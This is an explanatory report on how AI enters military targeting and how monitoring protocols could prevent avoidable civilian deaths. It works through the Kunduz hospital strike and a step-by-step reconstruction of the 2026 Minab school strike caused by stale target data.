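# Monitoring military AI to reduce avoidable civilian harm

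## How AI enters military targeting and what monitoring covers

In military targeting, armed forces decide what or whom to attack, choose a weapon, carry out the strike and judge its result. Over the past decade the United States, Israel, Ukraine and others have built artificial intelligence into this work. Software picks out vehicles and buildings in drone video, merges reports from many sensors onto one map, ranks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or missile battery should attack them. Some weapons also select and strike targets without a further human decision. A mistake at any of these points can kill civilians. Monitoring means watching the software, the data behind it and the people who use it, in order to catch mistakes before a strike or learn enough from them to prevent others.

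### A planned strike

Suppose analysts suspect that missiles are stored in a walled compound at the edge of a town. The compound will not move, and planners have days or weeks to prepare. American officers call this deliberate targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe it as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment.

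Analysts start by breaking the enemy's missile force down into launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command posts and the roads between them, then look for each part. Image-recognition models, which learn from labelled pictures, mark objects of interest in more satellite and drone imagery than any staff could view. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a satellite company executive's estimate that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the firm's images. Data-fusion software then links images to intercepted signals, radar returns and written reports about the same spot.

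If the compound looks promising, an analyst nominates it and opens an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on the site under its own identification code. The folder joins a target database that the regional command maintains, often starting long before any war. Language models can help by summarising documents and answering questions about them. Whatever function the folder gives for the building tends to carry through to later steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a separate manual for developing targets and taking them off the lists. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted its warning that careless work here can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

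Two reviews follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the folder describes the site correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against vetting every target, since that would strain the agencies and leave the riskiest cases with too little attention. They reserve it for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterised or may also have a civilian use, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. In validation, a board checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A compound that passes goes onto the joint target list. Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on the no-strike list, which staff must keep current. The list is useful only for places that someone has entered on it.

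Commanders usually have more targets than aircraft, so staff rank the nominated targets and cut off the list where resources run out. AI can produce this ranking quickly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders generating target lists by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and sorting them by strategic importance.

Specialists choose the weapon by feeding the compound's size, shape and hardness, together with the height and angle of delivery, into models that predict damage. Trained staff estimate how many civilians the strike might kill or injure. Software can rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) mentions an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. The casualty estimate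 depends on the folder, so even a careful calculation will be wrong if the folder lists a depot and the building now houses a clinic.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends the list. Targets whose expected civilian harm exceeds set limits go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The units ordered to strike are supposed to confirm that the target still matters and that they have its location right. In the last seconds of flight, terminal guidance steers the weapon onto its aimpoint. In some munitions, image-recognition software does this, even after the radio link has failed.

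Battle damage assessment is the last step in the targeting cycle. It establishes what a strike hit and what military effect it had, and it may lead to a second attack. The Joint Chiefs caution that the effects of a strike can take days, weeks or months to become clear, but Klare reports that current American software can go through damage reports and issue new target lists within minutes. A separate inquiry, the civilian harm assessment, is needed to find out whether the strike killed civilians.

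### A target found minutes earlier

Suppose a drone camera picks up a missile launcher on a road. Nobody has scheduled an attack on it, and it may be gone in ten minutes. An attack on it would require dynamic targeting, which is defined by the shortage of planning time. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, the term should not be equated with mobile targets, because it also covers fixed sites that turn up too late for the day's plan.

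The steps in targeting are called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An operator spots a launcher, points more sensors at it, confirms what and where it is, estimates how long it will stay, and keeps it in view. Staff then choose a weapon, check for restrictions, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, weigh the risk and obtain a decision. AI can do part of the work in nearly all of these steps. A vision model draws a box around the launcher, fusion software matches it to a radio emission, and a recommendation algorithm proposes the nearest armed aircraft. Even the handover to the weapon can be automatic. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* cites a representative of Palantir, an American data-analytics company, who described software that sends target data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot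 only has to confirm by releasing the missile.

The Joint Chiefs require the same diligence in a dynamic strike as in a planned one but accept that staff may know the target in less detail. An unexpected launcher has no target folder or history of review, so dynamic strikes tend to fail differently from planned ones. A planned strike can go wrong because a record was accurate years ago and nobody has checked it since. Dynamic strikes are more vulnerable to misread images and to reviewers having only seconds to object.

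### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Nearly all the software in these two examples is part of AI decision-support systems, which find, rank or describe possible targets, or plan strikes, while people formally make the decisions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Commanders have used computer aids for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", because such a system can weaken a person's judgement as well as help it.

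If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it attacks the farmer unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the farmer is harmed only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Monitors of autonomous weapons should therefore examine the limits that people set before launch (which types of target, what area, for how long) and any means of calling the weapon off. For decision-support systems, they should examine whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny, can turn the human decision into a formality.

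The same system can be an autonomous weapon in one configuration and not in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does so alone. A munition with terminal guidance is an autonomous weapon if it searches an area and selects a tank by itself, but not if an operator has chosen a particular tank and the software only holds the aim. A label in a purchasing document is therefore little help in classifying a system, and monitors need to know how a unit has configured it that day.

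### The Maven Smart System and the war in Iran

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting and data-fusion platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version in 2024, according to CSIS. Vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

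Large language models, which came later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has been used this way, but after a dispute over contract terms in 2026, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude and signed agreements with other companies. The change matters to monitors because test results for one model do not carry over to its replacement.

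The evidence on Maven's performance is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the output of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. CSIS also holds that Maven can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous, but gives no error rate to support this. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

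The scale of use there is easier to establish. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, says Maven played a part in almost all the American strikes. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. These figures don't show how much of the work on any single target the software did.

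Strikes came every four minutes, but staff may have had longer than that to prepare each one. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the tempo to decades of accumulated data that planners had brought together. The age of such data is also a hazard. One of the sites hit on the first day was a girls' school in Minab that had once been part of a military base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Later strikes would have to rely more on newly found targets, with less time for preparation.

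In Gaza, Israeli forces have used AI systems to nominate buildings and people for attack. One of these systems, Lavender, reportedly marked individuals as suspected militants. Ukraine's armed forces use AI to sift large volumes of intelligence and to help plan long-range strikes. Other militaries want similar capacity, and one European general told RUSI's researchers about wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day.

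### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of the law of war apply to each of these strikes, with or without AI. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Attackers may target civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A former barracks that now serves only as a school does not meet that test. Proportionality forbids a strike on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Proportionality depends on what a commander could reasonably expect before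 the strike, and it permits some civilian deaths. A monitor who looked only for breaches of law would therefore miss many deaths that one more check could have prevented.

### What a monitoring protocol contains

A monitoring protocol is a set of fixed rules for what staff check, record and report, who does each, and who must act on the findings. Its four tasks are to check, record, assess and correct. The example of the suspected missile compound shows what each involves.

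Before the strike, someone other than the analyst who nominated the compound looks at recent imagery, compares the coordinates with the no-strike list and asks what evidence the software's label is based on. During the strike, an observer watches for people entering the building and has the authority to stop the attack. Throughout, the system records what it displayed, which model version and data produced it, what the reviewer did and how long the reviewer took. Without this log, investigators cannot later tell whether an error came from a faulty model, a faulty map or a hurried approval.

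Assessing means finding out what the weapon hit and who was inside, then comparing that with what staff had predicted. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, considers this the most important task. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a human or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis adds that militaries seldom ask suppliers for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Correcting means acting on the finding. If the compound turned out to be a clinic, an authorized officer amends the folder, orders a search for other folders with the same fault, and restricts the model or suspends that kind of strike until the search is done.

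Testing before deployment differs from monitoring, although the two may use some of the same measurements. Testers ask whether a system works well enough to issue to troops. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI is prone to fail in tasks and surroundings its designers did not have in mind. War keeps creating such conditions, such as an unfamiliar city or a new type of camouflage. The resulting loss of accuracy, known as drift, appears only in use. Testing a vision model also cannot reveal that a target folder went out of date the following year or that a tired night shift approved everything on the screen.

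A court-martial decides after a strike whether a particular person broke a rule, and it needs proof of fault. Many targeting errors have no single culprit because several things contributed, such as an old map, a high-confidence label and a short deadline. Monitors try to work out what to change before the next strike. They need to hear about near misses, the errors that someone caught or that did no harm by luck, even though nobody will stand trial for them. Courts and monitors may want the same logs, which makes a protocol harder to design, because staff who expect a record to be used to convict them have a reason to write down less.

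## When a civilian death is avoidable

Monitors can only prevent deaths that somebody had a real chance of preventing. A civilian death is avoidable if four conditions hold:

1. Information that would have corrected the error or revealed the danger existed, or someone could have obtained it.
2. The information could have reached a person with the authority to stop the strike.
3. That person had time to act on it.
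4. A less harmful option was available, such as a smaller weapon, a later hour or no strike at all.

A death can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the rest. Suppose a family is hiding silently in the dark cellar of a house that fighters use, and nobody outside knows. A commander with a week to decide and a choice of bombs still has no way of finding out. If a neighbour knows about the family but the phone network is down, the information cannot reach anyone who could call off the strike. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) lists a man pushing a cart near an Islamic State mortar in Iraq in March 2017 among the civilians who entered a target area after the weapon's release, which left too little time to spare him. Soldiers under fire from a house may know that a family is inside but have nowhere to retreat to and only one aircraft overhead, carrying one size of bomb.

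The conditions are about what could have happened, so a death was avoidable if information that would have corrected the error was in a database that nobody opened. Monitors should then find out why nobody opened it.

Whether a death was avoidable also depends on how far back one looks. In early 2017 an American strike on a wanted man at a funeral in Mosul killed two civilians. Military assessors concluded that nobody could have predicted their presence with reasonable certainty. However, both surveillance aircraft had zoomed in on the target, and the assessors recommended adding another to watch the wider scene. It was probably too late to save the two civilians once the weapon was in the air, but it may not have been an hour earlier. If one looks back far enough, every death in a war is avoidable, because the government could have stayed out of it. The test therefore needs some limit on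 how much it can require of an attacker, such as the law of war's standard of what is "feasible".

### Feasible precautions and honest mistakes

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take and is the main source for Quéguiner's inventory of attackers' duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. For operations at sea or in the air, the article requires "all reasonable" precautions instead. But according to the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, the "feasible" standard covers air attacks on land targets.

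Article 57 does not define "feasible", but a 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other states adopted this meaning when they ratified Additional Protocol I. A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It called the duty to take feasible precautions high but not absolute. It expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets, but allowed them some discretion over which resources to use.

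The legal duty overlaps with the four conditions. Verification means searching for information, cancelling an attack depends on word reaching someone in time, and a different weapon may be the less harmful option. But an attack can comply with the duty and still cause avoidable harm, partly because military considerations count towards what is feasible. In November 2016 American forces attacked an Islamic State vehicle in Mosul with larger munitions than they needed, to save the smaller ones for later. They had also failed to notice two civilian cars passing by. The assessor found no breach of law or policy but objected that saving munitions should not have been the main consideration. If a smaller weapon would have spared the people in the cars, the harm was avoidable even though the choice was lawful. Staff can also breach the duty by skipping a required check that would have revealed nothing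 and so could not have prevented a death.

Governments commonly call such deaths mistakes. Whether an honest mistake is an excuse depends on who is accused and of what. Intentionally killing a civilian is a war crime. Hathaway and Khan show that several international courts have also convicted defendants for recklessness, or accepted it as sufficient. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Some scholars disagree and require knowledge, following the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Negligence is a lower standard, met when a person should have seen the risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross rejects it as a basis for the crime of attacking civilians. An analyst who sincerely trusted a faulty record is therefore unlikely to be a war criminal.

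States have less of an excuse, because a mistake must be reasonable as well as honest, according to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose argument Hathaway and Khan discuss. On that basis, Milanovic found Iran responsible under human rights law for shooting down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, even if the error was sincere. Human Rights Watch similarly argued in *Iran* (2026) that the strike on the Minab school, reportedly based on outdated data, was not a "blameless mistake", because the US military had not taken all feasible precautions. The organisation relied on press reports of a preliminary inquiry, but its reasoning is sound, because an officer's sincerity does not excuse a state that could have checked its data and did not.

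### Six causes of civilian deaths

The causes of civilian deaths differ in how much monitoring can do about them.

| Cause | What happens | What monitoring can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Attackers take civilians for fighters, or a home for a base | Much of it, if someone else reviews the evidence before the strike |
| Stale data | A record was once correct, but the place has changed | Most of it in planned strikes, because staff have time to compare the record with new imagery |
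| Civilians unseen near a valid target | People are indoors, or enter the area late | Some of it, through longer and wider observation; very little once the weapon is in flight |
| Weapon malfunction | A weapon misses or fails | Rarely the first failure, but possibly later ones, if staff trace the fault |
| Harm foreseen and accepted | A commander expects civilian deaths and judges them proportionate | The accuracy of the estimate, but not the policy on how many deaths to accept |
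| Deliberate attack | Attackers mean to kill civilians | Very little beforehand if commanders approve; records may help prosecutors later |

Misidentification often starts with a theory that later evidence seems to confirm. In November 2016, an American task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, in Syria. Operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. They bombed a truck that had left the compound, thought they saw a secondary explosion, and used that to get approval to strike three buildings. Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate or secondary explosions and decided that the factory was more likely a cotton gin. Before the strikes, a reviewer who hadn't been looking for explosives might have asked what else the bags could contain.

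Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) describe another form of the error, misassociation, in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. A drone crew follows the right vehicle, loses sight of it behind a building or in traffic, and starts following a similar one with a family in it. Rechecking the original intelligence would not help because it was correct, so someone has to check whether the crew is still following the same vehicle.

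In March 2017, the US-led coalition struck several bad targets in Tabqa, Syria, because its intelligence was out of date. It struck a "weapons factory" based on intelligence that was 10 and 28 months old and described the site's earlier use as a bakery and food distribution centre. It also struck a "police station" that had been a fire station. The case for striking one of two supposed headquarters rested on a single report that was almost six months old. Assessors accepted that the strikes on the headquarters had killed ten civilians. They rejected the claims of deaths at the other two sites for lack of evidence, although pictures of casualties had appeared online. Planners had identified the targets long before the strikes and held them back for the right moment in the ground offensive, so they had plenty of time to check them again.

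It is harder to say what monitoring could have done about a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. The weapons worked, but they also set off the explosives inside the factory, which wrecked much of the district. Planners had expected no civilian deaths, but as many as 70 people died, because displaced families were living nearby and the military did not know it. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the plan to get the casualty estimate low enough for approval.

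Estimates like this one matter for the deaths that commanders knowingly accept. A monitor cannot overrule a commander who is willing to accept ten civilian deaths, and some critics argue that permissive policies cause more civilian deaths than errors do. But a monitor can check whether strikes with an estimate of zero in fact kill no civilians. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, militaries do not calibrate their casualty models against the results of strikes.

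### How common misidentification is

Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, did much of this research at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. From 2006 to 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski report that about half the time, troops or aircrews had targeted the victims after mistaking them for fighters. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine enemy.

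*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and describes weapon malfunctions as much less frequent. In many of the misidentification cases, troops thought they were defending themselves when, for example, they fired on a driver who had not responded to warnings at a checkpoint or called in an air strike on people digging beside a road.

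The analysts reconstructed incidents from investigation reports, operational records and, when available, press and civil society accounts, and looked for patterns. Lewis and Ilachinski put the total at about 2,000 incidents in several countries, but elsewhere in the same paper they write of several thousand. The figure of about half applies to Afghanistan, and they do not say how many cases it is based on. A study by Lewis and Sarah Sewall covered all potential incidents over a period of years, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. That makes its findings more reliable than conclusions drawn from individual strikes that had recently been in the news.

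The figures for the air war in Iraq and Syria are quite different. Hathaway and Khan used more than 1,300 military assessments of alleged civilian harm between 2014 and 2018, which Khan had obtained by suing the Pentagon, and Khan's reporting for The New York Times from more than 100 casualty sites. Misidentification was a factor in only 4% of the cases the military accepted as credible, but in 17% of the cases at the sites the newspaper visited. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in about a fifth of the military's cases and in 37% of those at the visited sites, where it accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. More than half of the military's accepted cases involved someone who entered the target area between the weapon's release and its impact, but these cases accounted for just 10% of the casualties it acknowledged.

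Some of the difference from Afghanistan must be real, since soldiers at a checkpoint make different errors from aircrews bombing a city, but some probably reflects who did the counting. Strike video shows a pedestrian who walks into the frame, but investigators usually have to visit the site to discover that a supposed headquarters was a family home. Hathaway and Khan found only one case in the records in which American officials had gone to the site to collect evidence. The military's 4% is therefore likely to be too low, though it would also be unwise to apply CNA's figure of about half to an air campaign such as the one in Iran.

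Neither study reports how much of the harm came from stale data. Hathaway and Khan treat old intelligence mainly as a reason planners failed to detect civilians, while CNA mainly distinguishes misidentification from collateral damage. The share of deaths that regular updates to a target database could prevent is unknown.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, two years before Project Maven began, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The crew, which was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops, meant to hit a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away.

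The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without adequate preparation, and a critical communications system failed on the way, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015) reports that the crew, believing they were under missile attack, moved to an orbit eight miles from the target, which reduced their accuracy. The hospital broadly matched the description of the building they were looking for.

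The military already had the information that would have corrected them. Doctors Without Borders had given the hospital's coordinates to several American officials, and staff had entered them correctly in the no-strike list, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reported that no gunfire was coming from the hospital, which was another clue at the scene.

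The crew had no ready access to the no-strike list in flight. They had missed the briefing that would have mentioned the hospital, and broken equipment cut them off from updates. The military could have loaded the list onto the aircraft before take-off, so that the crew didn't need a radio to receive it. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) explains that the military began doing this afterwards.

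Whether there was time to prevent a death depends on which check is considered and when the victim died. The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff began calling American officials at about 2:19. Their messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38. The calls came too late for anyone who died in the first 11 minutes, but checking the target against the no-strike list before the first shot could have saved them. Those who died in the next 19 minutes might have lived if the messages had travelled faster, and investigators judged the response during this period inadequate. Doctors Without Borders maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour (Texas Public Radio, 2016), which would have left even more time to stop it.

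The crew also had the less harmful option of holding their fire. The Taliban building was somewhere else, so hitting the hospital did nothing for the mission. The deaths met all four conditions for being avoidable, and the simplest remedy would have been to carry a copy of the list on board.

The American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The investigators did not find a war crime, a term that U.S. Central Command said is typically reserved for intentional acts. In U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), Campbell approved recommendations for a review after every strike on a building and for back-up plans when communications fail. But he disapproved other findings and recommendations as unrelated to the proximate cause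 of the strike. That reasoning makes sense for deciding whom to discipline but less sense for prevention, because a weakness that played no part in this strike could cause another.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

Several small failures combined at Kunduz. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that such combinations are bound to occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling leaves so little slack between steps that a failure spreads before anyone can interrupt it. Extra alarms and back-ups may not help, since they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

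Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this prediction and called them high-reliability organisations. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, where jets land in quick succession on a short deck, close to fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited constant training, several people watching the same operation, and a willingness to let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the Berkeley researchers, but he found many near misses, and organisations that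 had reasons to play them down, and sided largely with Perrow.

Perrow's claim is about what a system will do over many years, while the four conditions apply to one death at a time, so a military can expect some accidents and still be able to prevent any particular one. Lewis and Ilachinski also think that the risk to civilians can never fall to zero, even with better technology. Hathaway and Khan accept that the errors they studied could count as normal accidents, but deny that those errors are inevitable or beyond remedy.

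For planned strikes, the evidence favours Hathaway and Khan. The process that produced the Tabqa targets was not tightly coupled. Planners had months, and anyone who read the files could see how old the intelligence was. Perrow's argument is stronger for dynamic strikes, which have far less slack. It would also be stronger for planned strikes if armed forces used AI to remove the pauses in which someone might notice that the intelligence was old.

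Another reason the carrier is an imperfect model is that its crew sees a crash and learns of the mistake at once, whereas a targeting staff may not learn what its strike did. Lewis told PBS, in *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, that attackers who bomb a building do not know who is in it beforehand or what the effect was afterwards. A targeting staff could adopt all the carrier's habits and still repeat an error for months because nobody had told them that their last strike killed civilians.

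## The Minab school strike, traced step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. No American strike had killed so many civilians since 1991. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American target records still listed it that way about ten years after Iran separated it from the base.

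This was a planned strike on a fixed target, so the military had years to find the error, and at least one analyst did. Satellite images show the building's history. Nearly everything known about what happened inside the American military comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an internal inquiry. The Pentagon had not published that inquiry by mid-October.

### From naval base to school

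Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. They also show that nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the building's walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and notes that a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Anyone who checked a recent image or searched online therefore had a fair chance of identifying the building as a school.

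Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* found that some of the pupils were children of Guard officers at the base and others were local children. The parents' jobs don't affect the children's civilian status under the rule of distinction.

### The analyst's note of 2019

In July 2026, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and summarised press reports about the inquiry. As early as 2019, an analyst had noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but did so in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

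The missing connection was an old problem. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a central database, MIDB, that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years late. Congress's audit office had pointed out deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the central one, so a correction in one of them reaches the people who build strike lists only if somebody passes it on. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery did not spread widely enough among staffs and agencies, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

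It is also unclear which agency was responsible for updating the Minab entry. Every target in the database has an agency assigned to keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that for Minab this was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

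The later reviews are more troubling than the lost note because they should have made up for it. A former defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a target is in the database, staff might not look at it again until someone considers striking it. Minab apparently got more attention than that but kept its label. What the reviewers looked at is not public. If they mainly reread the existing entry, they would have found it internally consistent each time. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, asked in his own letter what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens to the target afterward.

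### The warnings before the war

Over decades, the United States had drawn up plans and targets for a war with Iran, and staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war began. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) summarises the account of CNN's sources, who said that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Three people described the warnings, and two of them said that senior commanders had gone ahead for the sake of "expediency", because they did not want to hold up the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, and that analysts could not update all the information in time.

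Intelligence officers were already expected to check out-of-date DIA information against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the early findings told The New York Times that they did not yet know why nobody had done so for Minab.

The military could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. A decade-old entry for a building on the edge of a base is surely one of the risky cases for which the Joint Chiefs reserve vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command requested vetting.

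Reviewers normally check targets once more 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to Albergotti, they ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if something seems odd. But reviewers who have only an old picture and an old description will see nothing odd, so they won't ask for the comparison that would have shown them the change. Comparing the images first and having people review the differences would be safer.

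Even the old imagery may have been enough to identify the school. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The play area had been visible for two years by then, so if the date is right, the military could have spotted it by looking carefully at the imagery it already had.

American forces struck 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours, and checking them all beforehand would have been a modest amount of work for a military that, according to the senators, had spent weeks planning the war. If an analyst spent ten minutes comparing each target's entry with a recent image, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would need much longer, and the imagery has to be available.

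Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry makes the schedule look tighter. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays its account that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff with much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. Both descriptions can be true, because the military had plenty of time to correct the database but very little to correct the final list. The shortage of time at the end is a reason to check early and does not excuse the failure to check.

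### The missing specialist and the silent software

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to the same account of Bloomberg's findings. The Intercept (2026) reported that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one. Even so, a specialist might not have saved the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on updating it. A specialist who only compared the coordinates with that list might have missed the school, though one who searched for schools near the base would probably have found it.

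Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target, but it raised no flag on Minab.

The war began at about 9:40 that morning with strikes on Tehran. The school's staff decided to send the children home and began calling parents. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second followed less than a minute later. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates reports of civilian harm, also quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said a teacher and the principal had moved pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area. Parents who had come to collect their children were among the dead.

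These deaths meet all four conditions for being avoidable. Information that would have corrected the error was available publicly and in the military's own systems. It could have reached the commanders who approved the list, and they had time to act on it. Leaving that one building off the list would have been less harmful and would not have weakened the campaign, because the building had no military use.

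### How many people died

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most of the total |
| NPR, in a March report carried by Michigan Public (2026) | At least 165 | Many |
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 | 123 |

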